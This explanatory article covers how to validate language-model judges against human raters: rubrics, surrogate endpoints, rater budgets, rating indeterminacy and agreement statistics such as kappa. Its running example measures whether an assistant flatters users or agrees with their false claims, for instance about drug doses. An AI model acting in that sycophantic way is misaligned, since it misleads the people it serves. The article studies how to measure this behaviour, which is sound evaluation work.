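# Model judges in place of human raters: agreement, blinding and what is lost without independent human review

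## What a model judge is and what it replaces

A model judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to score or label the output of another model. Researchers who study how language models behave use model judges in place of human raters to read answers or whole conversations and decide whether they are correct, helpful, harmful or dishonest. The practice grew out of testing translation software and chatbots, and in many studies the judge's scores are now the main result.

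Suppose a team has 10,000 transcripts of conversations between users and an assistant, half from before a change in the assistant's training and half from after it. The team wants to know whether the assistant flattered the user in each one. It could pay people to read them. At an assumed three minutes per transcript, one reading of the whole set takes 500 hours, and a second reader for each transcript doubles that. The team could instead write instructions once and send them to a model with every transcript. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices for the 21 models tested as judges, from $0.15 to $5.00 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If each transcript with its instructions runs to 2,000 tokens, the set comes to 20 million tokens and costs between $3 and $100, plus a little for the short verdicts. Using a model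 is much cheaper than paying people, and the main difficulty is interpreting the results.

### What goes in and what comes out

The judge receives the transcript, a rubric (the written criteria and scale a rater applies) and sometimes a reference answer. In the flattery case, the rubric needs to define whether praise for a good idea counts, whether agreeing with a false claim without praise counts, and where ordinary politeness ends. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a paper critical of using model judges, describes three things a judge can return: a result, an explanation of the result, and suggestions for improving the output. Usually only the result is included in the statistics.

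A model judge's result comes in one of three formats. The judge can score a single output, for example by rating its flattery from 1 to 10. It can choose between two outputs written for the same prompt, or declare a tie. Or it can return a pass or a fail, here "did not flatter" or "flattered".

Each format has drawbacks. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of models. With *n* models there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 6 models need 15 comparisons per question and 20 models need 190. Single scores avoid this growth but can miss small differences between two answers, and they may change when the team switches to another judge. Pass-or-fail labels give a simple rate but don't record how bad a failure was.

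A reference answer can matter more than the format. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, pairs of answers to ten maths questions in both orders, for 20 judgments in all. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20. When instructed to solve the problem before grading, it did so in 6, and when given a solution it had produced separately, in 3. GPT-4 could solve these problems, but seeing wrong answers was enough to make it grade them incorrectly. A team that studies flattery can't use this aid, because flattery has no worked solution to include in the prompt.

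A script can do the marking without a model judge when a question has one short answer, or when code comes with unit tests (small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected output). The script may still be a bad test, because unit tests miss bugs, but anyone can read its rule and see what it counts. Scripts are less useful for judging quality. For example, a script could count the phrase "great question" in 10,000 transcripts but could not assess whether the questions were good. Zheng and colleagues used model judges because most of their questions were open-ended and had no reference answer, which makes a rule-based program extremely hard to write.

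### The measurement a study rests on

The team has to choose what clinical trials call a primary endpoint, the one measurement, fixed in advance, on which a study's main claim rests. Under ICH's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), a guideline shared by drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States, this should be the variable that gives the most relevant and convincing evidence on the trial's main objective. There should generally be only one, and the protocol should define it exactly. Even "mortality" is too vague by this standard, since investigators could compare the proportion alive on a given date or the whole distribution of survival times. "Flattery" is vaguer still. The share of transcripts with any flattery and the number of flattering remarks per conversation are separate endpoints, and a change in training could affect one without the other.

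ICH also asks investigators to set cut-offs beforehand, because knowing the results could easily bias the choice. A team makes this mistake if it scores flattery from 1 to 10 and decides only after seeing the scores that 7 and above counts as flattery.

A substitute endpoint, called a surrogate endpoint in medicine, is an easier measurement that stands in for the one of real interest. Blood pressure is a good surrogate for stroke risk. Enough trials have shown that lowering systolic pressure lowers this risk, so a new trial can measure pressure instead and finish sooner with fewer patients. Between 2010 and 2012, the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved 45 percent of new drugs on the basis of a surrogate endpoint.

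Other substitutes have failed badly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythm. It enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, 755 patients received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. The investigators stopped early, after a mean follow-up of ten months. Total mortality was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and death from disturbed rhythm was 3.6 times as high. The review argues that doctors then applied the result to kinds of heart disease the trial did not cover, so generalising from a substitute's failure takes as much care as generalising from its success.

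A measurement can track the outcome and still give the wrong answer about a treatment. *Innovations in Pediatric Therapeutics Development*, a paper on drug trials in children, states the rule as "A Correlate Does not a Surrogate Make". The marker being measured may play no part in how the disease causes harm, or the treatment may affect the patient in other ways that the marker does not reflect.

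Something similar can happen with flattery. Suppose a judge's scores correlate well with human ratings on ordinary transcripts, partly because flattering replies tend to contain stock phrases of praise. The new training removes those phrases, but the assistant still agrees with whatever the user believes. The judge's scores then drop sharply while human readers find the assistant about as flattering as before, so the scores no longer match human ratings.

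In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) measured a gap between model and human scores in search. They took systems entered in a 2024 task at TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search technology, and reordered each system's results with Umbrela, a toolkit that prompts a language model to rate how relevant a document is. Human assessments confirmed that the reordering improved the results. But when Umbrela was also used to score them, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering, while the human labels put them between 0.68 and 0.72. Umbrela's labels and the human labels differed on which of two systems was better in 18 percent of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems. This is close to a worst case, because the judge had become part of the systems it was scoring. A team that filters its training data with a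 model and then scores the outcome with the same model is in a similar position.

ICH names three kinds of evidence for a substitute: a plausible mechanism, a demonstrated link between the substitute and the outcome, and trials in which treatment effects on the substitute matched those on the outcome. A study of how often the judge and humans agree on a fixed set of transcripts provides the second kind. The third requires both humans and the judge to rate the two models being compared, and both sets of ratings must show the same difference between the models. ICH adds that a relationship found for one product need not hold for another that works differently, so the flattery team may need to validate its judge again when the training method changes.

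### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or parallel ratings give the same result. Validity is how far a rating measures what people say it measures. Chehbouni and colleagues, who borrow the distinction from the social sciences, tie reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. In the simplest form,

score = true value + *b* + *e*,

where *b* is a constant bias and *e* is noise that varies from one transcript to the next. Averaging over *n* transcripts divides the typical size of the noise by the square root of *n* (if the errors are independent), so with 5,000 transcripts per model the noise shrinks about seventyfold. The bias does not shrink at all. If *b* is equal for both models it cancels when the team subtracts one average from the other. If it differs between them, a situation called differential error, the gap goes straight into the result. Scale,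 the great strength of model judges, therefore buys reliability and leaves validity where it was.

Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first would be perfectly repeatable but worthless. Two of the judges they tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed a milder form of this problem. Both scored above 0.95 on repeatability while favouring one position by more than ten percentage points over an even split. High repeatability was to be expected because the tests ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

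Early studies of model judges mostly relied on convergent validity, meaning that a new measure correlates with an established one, here human scores. Chehbouni and colleagues object that this is only part of what makes a measure valid, and that the human scores may themselves be poor. For example, a flattery rubric that mentions only praise omits half the concept, and a score that rises with any friendly tone also measures something other than flattery. A judge with either flaw could still correlate fairly well with human raters who used the same rubric.

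### What "independent" means

Whether human ratings can check a model judge depends on who gave them and what those people knew. "Independent" is used loosely for three things. Raters may be independent of the developer, meaning they did not build the model or the judge; of the judge's scores, meaning they have not seen them; or of the condition, meaning they do not know which model or experimental arm produced the text. Where a trial cannot hide the treatment from everyone, ICH wants clinical assessments from staff who do not treat the patients and who stay blind to the treatment. That covers independence from the developer and the condition, but the judge's scores need a separate rule because a person who has just read a fluent verdict may defer to it. Fully independent human review meets all three requirements, and the studies that established model judges met them unevenly.

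### From word overlap to MT-Bench

Automatic substitutes for human raters predate today's language models. In 2002, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues complained in *BLEU* that human evaluations of machine translation could take months and used labour that nobody could reuse. They proposed a formula, an "automated understudy to skilled human judges", that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. ROUGE, a later formula that became a standard measure for summaries, also relies on such overlap, so both formulas underrate a good paraphrase.

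Researchers next trained metrics on human ratings. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, trained the language model BERT on about 6.5 million artificially altered sentence pairs, then fine-tuned it on a few thousand human ratings. On translations into English from a 2017 competition, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.82 for BLEURT and 0.48 for a sentence-level version of BLEU. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, trained similar metrics on three kinds of human judgment, including the amount of editing a translation needed, and let the metrics use the source text as well as a reference translation. Trained metrics still carry a risk that Sellam and colleagues identified. A metric trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to separate the best systems of 2019, because the systems have improved since those ratings were collected.

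*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) applied the idea to the behaviour of a model rather than the quality of a text. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They then fine-tuned a version of GPT-3, called GPT-judge, on about 22,000 labelled answers to classify answers as true or false. GPT-judge matched the human labels on 90 to 96 percent of answers from models whose answers were not in its training data. It also matched 89.5 percent of the labels on a human participant's answers, but this is a much weaker result because 94 percent of those answers were true, so a rule that called every answer true would have matched more of the labels.

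Lin and colleagues carried out all the human evaluations and labeled the answers themselves, so GPT-judge's accuracy is its agreement with its own developers. They had outsiders check the questions, and one disagreed with their reference answers on 7 of 100. They used human evaluation for every main result on generated answers and offered GPT-judge to others as a cheap alternative.

MT-Bench, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, made the practice respectable. Six models answered its 80 two-part questions. GPT-4, prompted but not specially trained for the task, compared the answers in pairs, and 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85 percent of the time on the first part of the questions, and two human raters agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66 and 63 percent.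 The figures without ties became the famous ones, and the paper's abstract reports them as "over 80%". They leave out roughly a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and humans, and Norman and colleagues have since found that they shrink considerably after a correction for chance.

The study also provides some of the evidence that ICH would ask for before accepting a substitute. The six models' win rates under GPT-4 closely followed those under human raters, so the judge roughly matched humans in comparing models overall as well as in single verdicts. Agreement was nearly 100 percent for models far apart but only around 70 percent for closely matched models, where it would be most useful.

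The record on independence is mixed. In Chatbot Arena, the companion project, members of the public voted between two anonymous models and learned the names only afterwards. On MT-Bench, when a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's verdict. Raters called it reasonable in 75 percent of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34 percent. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better. It may equally show that a confident explanation easily sways raters, and the figures are consistent with both readings. The study also measured helpfulness but largely neglected safety, as the researchers acknowledge in its limitations section. They expected that the same method could measure honesty or harm with a changed prompt, but did not test this.

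People began using model judges without waiting for such tests. Dietz and colleagues report that by 2025 Microsoft was using OpenAI's models to assess the relevance of Bing search results. Human assessors need coordination, training and a lot of time to do this work. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments in five weeks, roughly 180 times the number of human votes behind MT-Bench. With a judge that fast, a team can rescore all 10,000 transcripts after every change to its model, a pace no panel of human readers could match.

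## Choosing the human raters to compare against

To check a model judge, a team needs a human reference, a set of human ratings of the same items. It must decide who the raters are, how many read each item, what instructions they get and what happens when they disagree. These decisions can change which judge looks best, so the team should make them before it sees any of the judge's scores.

### Who should rate

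The choice of raters depends on whose judgment the score should represent. In the flattery study, ordinary users can tell whether a reply feels flattering, but they may miss that the assistant has agreed with a false claim about drug doses, which a pharmacist would notice. If the team is worried about how flattery affects teenagers, the raters should include some teenagers.

Health researchers often choose experts as raters even where patients might be better placed to answer. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people rated answers from language models. Clinicians from a single specialty were the most common raters, both in studies of clinical work and in studies of public health, which includes patient education. Yet raters in the public health studies were more often asked whether an answer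 was understandable than those in the clinical studies, and clinicians can only guess what patients would understand. Panels generally had five members or fewer. Experts also have their own preferences, and some clinicians favor answers written by people.

### Splitting the rating budget

Suppose the flattery team can collect 1,000 human ratings, which would take 50 hours at three minutes each. It could get one rating for each of 1,000 transcripts, or have 50 people rate the same 20. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare this to reviewing a restaurant by having 1,000 people each try one meal or 20 people all try the same 50 meals. They write that most researchers settle for one to five raters per item.

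In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used simulation to look for the best way to split a rating budget between the number of items and the number of raters per item. They fitted statistical distributions to five sets of real ratings and drew simulated human ratings from each one for a chosen split. They then simulated two machines, which can stand for two candidate judges. Machine A answered as the human raters would, and machine B did the same with some added errors. A is better by construction, so a good split should make the difference detectable. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and recorded the smallest at which the difference between A and B was statistically significant.

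The answer depended on the metric used to score the model judges. Accuracy compares the most common human label for each item with the model judge's most common label. Total variation compares the full distributions of labels. If 60 percent of raters call a reply flattering and the model judge does so in 90 percent of its runs, the total variation is 0.3.

| Ratings | Accuracy: smallest budget | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: smallest budget | Total variation: raters per item |
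|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible labels | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible labels | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets. When each machine gives many responses per item, B's most common label tends not to reflect its extra errors, so B's accuracy catches up with A's. In one set of runs with 2,500 ratings, A scored higher than B on accuracy 86 percent of the time with a single rater on each of 2,500 items, but only 23 percent of the time with 250 raters on each of 10 items. Total variation worked better with many raters per item. On every dataset, at least one measure needed no more than 1,000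 ratings, and the split that needed the fewest ratings almost always used more than ten raters per item.

A team should not copy the right-hand columns directly, because the best splits for total variation covered only about one to eight items (each budget divided by the number of raters). Eight transcripts can't represent all the ways an assistant flatters people, however many raters read them. The best split in the simulations was also different when the aim was to estimate the size of the difference between A and B. For total variation, one to eight raters per item then gave the narrowest confidence intervals. Pandita and colleagues could not afford to check their results on newly collected ratings.

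The figure of 1,000 is also optimistic when the same people rate many items. A strict rater is strict on every transcript, so 20 ratings from one person contain less information than 20 ratings from different people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by resampling real ratings with the raters' identities attached. In the toxicity data, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, the number of ratings needed to separate the machines by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. In the chatbot safety data, where the machines differed less, accuracy did not separate them even with 50,000 ratings, the largest number tested.

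For the flattery team, ten raters on each of 100 transcripts would be a reasonable use of 1,000 ratings if the team wants to know how raters' opinions split. If it only wants one label per transcript, two raters on each of 500 would probably be better. Either way, the team should record which rater gave each rating so that strict and lenient raters can be corrected for later.

### Instructions and disagreements

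The judge and the human raters should get the same rubric, but often they don't. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how researchers had used SummEval, a popular set of human ratings of news summaries. The original raters saw five summaries together and scored each one from 1 to 5. Later researchers checked model judges against these ratings but had the judges score summaries singly or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. Some changed the definition of fluency, and others gave none. If a judge's scores then differ from the human ratings, the difference in instructions may be the cause.

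Practice items help find gaps in a rubric before the real rating starts. If trainees disagree about whether "great question" counts as flattery, the team can add a rule. But if developers keep correcting trainees until everyone gives the developers' answer, the human ratings will mostly reflect the developers' own opinions.

Raters will still disagree after training, and the team can either have them discuss the disagreements or keep the ratings as they are. Raters may disagree because one of them skipped a line, read the rubric differently, or thought two answers were both reasonable and picked one. Discussion works well for fixing a skipped line, but when raters have a real difference of opinion, the outcome may only reflect who argues best. A safe procedure is to have everyone rate alone, save those ratings, and hold a discussion afterwards if the study needs a single label.

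### When more than one rating is defensible

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied rating indeterminacy, where a rater could reasonably give more than one answer to an item. Evaluators usually make each rater choose one answer, treat the majority answer as correct and pick the judge that matches it most often, but this can lead them to pick the wrong judge.

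In a hypothetical case, a user shares a business plan and an assistant replies, "This is a strong start, though your costs look low." Of 100 raters, 20 find only the label "flattered" reasonable, 50 find only "did not flatter" reasonable, and 30 find both reasonable. The proportions follow an example by Guerdan and colleagues.

| | "Flattered" | "Did not flatter" |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, if the 30 undecided raters split evenly | 35 | 65 |
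| Select all that apply | 50 | 80 |

The forced-choice row depends on which label the 30 undecided raters pick. If they all pick "did not flatter" to be safe, the result is 20 to 80, and if they all pick the other label, it is 50 to 50, though nobody has changed their mind about the reply. The team also can't tell from the forced choices how many raters were undecided, because a split of 35 to 65 could equally come from 100 raters who each find only one label reasonable.

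Suppose the team runs two judges 100 times each on this item. Judge X rates each label reasonable as often as the human raters do, and rates both reasonable equally often, but it always picks "flattered" when both are reasonable. Under forced choice it picks "flattered" 50 times, 15 points more than the humans. Judge Y never rates both labels reasonable and picks "flattered" 35 times, which matches the humans exactly, so the team chooses judge Y. But if the team wants to count every transcript that at least half of readers could reasonably call flattering, it should count this one, which judge X would have included and judge Y leaves out.

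Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, measuring how well each filtered outputs and estimated how common a property was. Judges chosen by the standard method performed up to 31 percent worse than those chosen with select-all ratings. In an earlier version of the study, with eight judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo came out ahead in one comparison based on forced choices for rating the fluency of summaries. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the share of fluent summaries most accurately, and picking GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points of error.

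These are bad cases rather than typical ones, and the human data were partly hypothetical because the datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers had to assume what share of people who gave a negative label would also have accepted the positive one, and they tried a range of values. When that share was below about 20 to 30 percent, comparing the full split of forced choices worked nearly as well as using select-all ratings. Majority labels did worse even when the share was small.

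The simplest remedy is to add a "both are reasonable" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. The team can also ask raters to select every reasonable label, though this takes more effort per item. If it has already collected forced choices, it can collect both forced-choice and select-all ratings on a small sample and use the relationship between them to adjust the rest. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings were enough for this adjustment to work almost as well as collecting select-all ratings for every item.

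### How human ratings go wrong

Using select-all ratings assumes that raters have a settled view to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on people's ratings.) In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, the same person's scores for nearly identical items differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 percent of cases. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

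Wording also affected raters' scores. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one person gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm score of 100 and a rephrased version a 0. Across pairs of requests with the same meaning, 17 percent of raters' scores were more than 30 points apart. That figure comes from only three pairs, so the rate for other material could be quite different.

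Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. A large panel would mostly average out random inconsistency, but not a systematic difference like this one. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority label on 18.6 percent of requests, so a routine decision about whom to exclude can change a large share of the labels. The consistent raters weren't necessarily right. Someone who scores everything as 100 is perfectly consistent, so part of the link between consistency and higher scores may come from how the researchers measured consistency. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a team can't screen for it when recruiting, but it can repeat a few items during the task and report how often raters contradict themselves.

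Raters may also reward a confident tone or tidy formatting, especially when they lack the knowledge to check the content. A model judge with the same preferences will agree with these raters and so look accurate. The flattery team could test the effect of formatting by showing different raters the same reply with and without headings and bullet points.

### Raters who use language models

Some human ratings may come from a model. Many studies recruit raters on crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, which pay people for short online tasks. In 2023, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* estimated that 33 to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a summarising task. More recently, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users told researchers they had used one for some of their survey work, according to Stanford's business school.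 In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed some that seemed to come from a model. Nine of the 155 admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

Fully automated respondents seem to be rarer. A study covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* found very little evidence of AI agents on most platforms. The exception was Mechanical Turk, where 16 percent of the data showed signs of automation, more likely caused by scripted bots than by AI agents.

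All of these figures come from surveys and writing tasks. The rate for rating tasks could be lower, since clicking a number is easier than writing a paragraph, but a long transcript gives raters a reason to paste it into a chatbot and ask for the answer. Chatbot use would also be hard to detect, since the researchers whom Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed mostly relied on suspiciously fast completion and a machine-like writing style, which a rating doesn't have.

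Raters who copy a chatbot's answers make a model judge look better than it is. Suppose a judge agrees with unaided raters on 75 percent of items and with raters who copy a chatbot on 95 percent. If 30 percent of the ratings come from copiers, the measured agreement is 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 95 = 81 percent. Supervised sessions and identity checks reduce the risk, according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a psychology review. A team that can't afford them could at least record how long each rating takes and ask raters afterwards, without penalty, whether they used a model.

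### Why an imperfect human reference is still useful

Human ratings have many faults, but checking a judge against a second model instead can miss mistakes that both models make. Suppose a judge and a human reference each get 10 percent of pass-or-fail labels wrong, independently. They will agree on 82 percent of items, and every disagreement means one of them is wrong. If a second judge is wrong on exactly the same 10 percent as the first, the two will agree on every item and the team will find none of the errors.

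Real judges are closer to the second case than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested nine leading language models from seven families on deciding whether one statement follows from another, and together they provided about as much information as two independent votes. By a standard formula, if every pair of *n* votes has the same correlation *r*, the votes are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, so nine votes are equivalent to two when *r* is about 0.44.

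Kohli's result shows that using more models is a weak way to check a model, but not that people's errors are independent of a judge's. Some surely aren't, since developers train many models on human ratings and the models can learn the raters' preferences. A human reference is most useful where people and models have different weaknesses. For example, people get tired and skip lines, while a judge may consistently favor whichever answer comes first. Where both favor the same thing, such as neat formatting, the team needs a separate test with a known answer.

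### What makes the reference independent

Raters should be independent of the developers, and they should not see the judge's scores or know which condition produced each item. If the developers write the rubric, as they often must, people outside the team should still do the rating. The items should also be new to the judge. If a team rewrites its judge's prompt until the verdicts match 100 human ratings, it needs human ratings of different items to measure how good the judge is.

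The rule against showing raters the judge's scores also covers suggestions they are free to reject. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 410 raters, some raters saw labels proposed by a language model before giving their own. The suggestions did not save time, but raters felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. Grading models against these labels raised some scores by as much as 0.56 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

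The flattery team should hide the condition from raters by removing names and dates and mixing the transcripts from before and after the training change. Each rater should work alone, without help from a chatbot, and the team should keep these first ratings even if the panel later agrees on a single label.

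## Measuring agreement between judge and humans

Suppose the flattery team has one human label for each of 200 transcripts and runs its judge on the same 200. The humans flag 20 transcripts as flattering, the judge flags 24, and 12 are on both lists.

| | Judge: flattered | Judge: did not flatter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: flattered | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Humans: did not flatter | 12 | 168 | 180 |
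| Total | 24 | 176 | 200 |

The labels match on 12 + 168 = 180 transcripts, so raw agreement is 90 percent. A judge that never flagged anything would also reach 90 percent, because the humans left 180 transcripts unflagged.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. The humans flag 10 percent of transcripts and the judge flags 12 percent. If both flagged at random at these rates, they would both flag 0.10 × 0.12 = 1.2 percent of transcripts and both pass 0.90 × 0.88 = 79.2 percent, so they would agree on 80.4 percent. Kappa is the observed gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain:

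κ = (0.900 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.49.

The judge that never flags anything gets a kappa of 0.

Kappa doesn't show which way the judge errs. The judge's sensitivity, the share of flattering transcripts it flags, is 12/20 = 0.60. Its specificity, the share of other transcripts it doesn't flag, is 168/180 = 0.93. Its precision, the share of its flags that the humans confirm, is 12/24 = 0.50. Half of its flags are false alarms despite the high specificity, because the other transcripts are nine times as common as flattering ones. If the table's counts of misses (8) and false alarms (12) were swapped, kappa would still be 0.49, but sensitivity would fall to 0.50 and precision would rise to 0.60. For this reason, *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) asks researchers to publish the table itself, or at least precision and sensitivity.

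The sensitivity estimate also comes from only 20 transcripts. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.78, so the judge may miss anywhere from about 22 to 61 percent of the flattery.

### Which statistic to use

Kappa depends on how common the behaviour is. In the next table, the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, and only the share of transcripts that humans flag changes.

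| Share humans flag | Raw agreement | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93% | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.90 |

The top row combines high agreement with low kappa, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. Kappa differs across the three rows even though the judge makes errors at the same rates in each, so a team can't compare kappas from two datasets unless the behaviour is about equally common in both.

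Gwet's coefficient, also called AC1, avoids the paradox by estimating chance agreement differently. With two labels and an average flag rate *q*, it sets chance agreement at 2*q*(1 − *q*). Here *q* is 0.11, so chance agreement is 0.196 and the coefficient is 0.88 for the judge that finds 12 of the 20 flattering transcripts. But the judge that never flags anything scores 0.89. Gwet's coefficient can help a team check whether raters apply a rubric alike when nearly every item gets the same label, but it is a poor main measure for a judge meant to find something rare.

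Krippendorff's alpha handles more than two raters, missing ratings, and ordered scales on which a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1. It suits a panel in which different people rated different transcripts. For the 200 transcripts, which have two raters and pass-or-fail labels, alpha is 0.49, the same as kappa, so the team gains nothing by reporting both. Rao and Callison-Burch show that Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are also identical to one another on such labels, so reporting all three adds no evidence beyond reporting one.

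When scores are numerical, an ordinary correlation does not detect a constant gap between the judge and the humans. A judge that scores every transcript exactly two points below the humans still has a correlation of 1 with them. A rank correlation is enough for a team that only wants to pick out the most flattering transcripts to read. A team that reports average scores needs a measure of absolute agreement, such as the intraclass correlation, which falls when one rater's scores are consistently higher or lower than another's.

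*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the intraclass correlation to compare twelve graduate students with six models on 150 items from six benchmarks. Agreement between the average student and the average model was 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.81 from 0 to 10, and 0.84 from 0 to 100. These differences are modest, and the 0–10 scale did best on the MT-Bench items, so the results don't settle which scale to use. The breakdown by benchmark matters more, because pooling very different tasks can make judges look reliable on all of them. On the 0–5 scale, the reliability of the panel of models was 0.94 over all items, but 0.63 on MT-Bench and 0.57 on news summaries, where the students reached 0.90 and 0.93.

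### Comparing the judge with a human rater

A judge's agreement with humans is best compared with how well humans agree with each other, because some tasks are hard for people too and no fixed value of kappa is good enough for every task. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) applied this comparison to 54 judges. Of these, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, and 27 of those 36 also came close enough to the agreement among the human raters, whose average kappa with each other was 0.801.

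A judge's agreement score has to be compared with the human score on the same items. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that the best judge on PandaLM, a set of paired answers, had a kappa of 0.753, while human raters reached 0.920. On 200 items from the Judge's Verdict data, the best judge's kappa was only 0.620, but the human figure was lower still, at 0.562. The published human figure for the full dataset is much higher, at 0.801, which may be partly because Yang and colleagues calculated theirs differently. A team that used 0.801 as its threshold would have rejected a judge that scored higher than the human raters on those 200 items.

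A paper must also measure the judge and the human raters against the same reference. Suppose every rater, human or model, independently gives the correct pass-or-fail label 80 percent of the time. Two raters then agree on 68 percent of items. The majority vote of three raters is correct about 90 percent of the time, so a fourth rater agrees with it on 74 percent of items. A paper that compares its judge with the majority (74 percent) and its humans with each other (68 percent) would make the judge look better than the humans, though all of them are equally accurate.

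### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues show how much the choice of statistic can matter. They ran 21 judges on three benchmarks: MT-Bench, where the human labels record which of two answers people preferred; JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct; and RewardBench, which pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

| Benchmark | Comparisons | Raw agreement | Kappa | Average gap |
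|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 | 10 points |

Balanced labels lower chance agreement, which should narrow the gap between percent agreement and kappa. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, yet say it is largest on MT-Bench because the labels there are balanced. If "first answer", "second answer" and "tie" are equally common, two random raters agree a third of the time, and 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. Without ties, random raters agree half the time and kappa is 0.70. Neither kappa is close to the reported values.

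The likely reason is that the two columns use different denominators. Raw agreement leaves out every comparison that the human called a tie, and kappa appears to include them. As a rough check, GPT-4 agreed with humans 85 percent of the time without ties in the study by Zheng and colleagues, which becomes 0.70 after correcting for a chance level of 50 percent. With ties, it agreed 66 percent of the time, which becomes 0.49 after correcting for a chance level of 33 percent. So of the 36 points between 85 percent and 0.49, chance correction explains about 15 and ties the other 21. The split may differ for the 21 newer judges, but their average gap is about the same size. On RewardBench, which has no ties, kappa is close to the value expected from chance correction alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.6 percent agreement should give a kappa of 0.91, and its reported kappa is 0.90.

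The MT-Bench kappas also look less alarming when compared with agreement between humans. Zheng and colleagues' human raters agreed with each other 63 percent of the time, ties included, which is a kappa of about 0.44 by the same calculation. Around half of the 21 judges scored higher.

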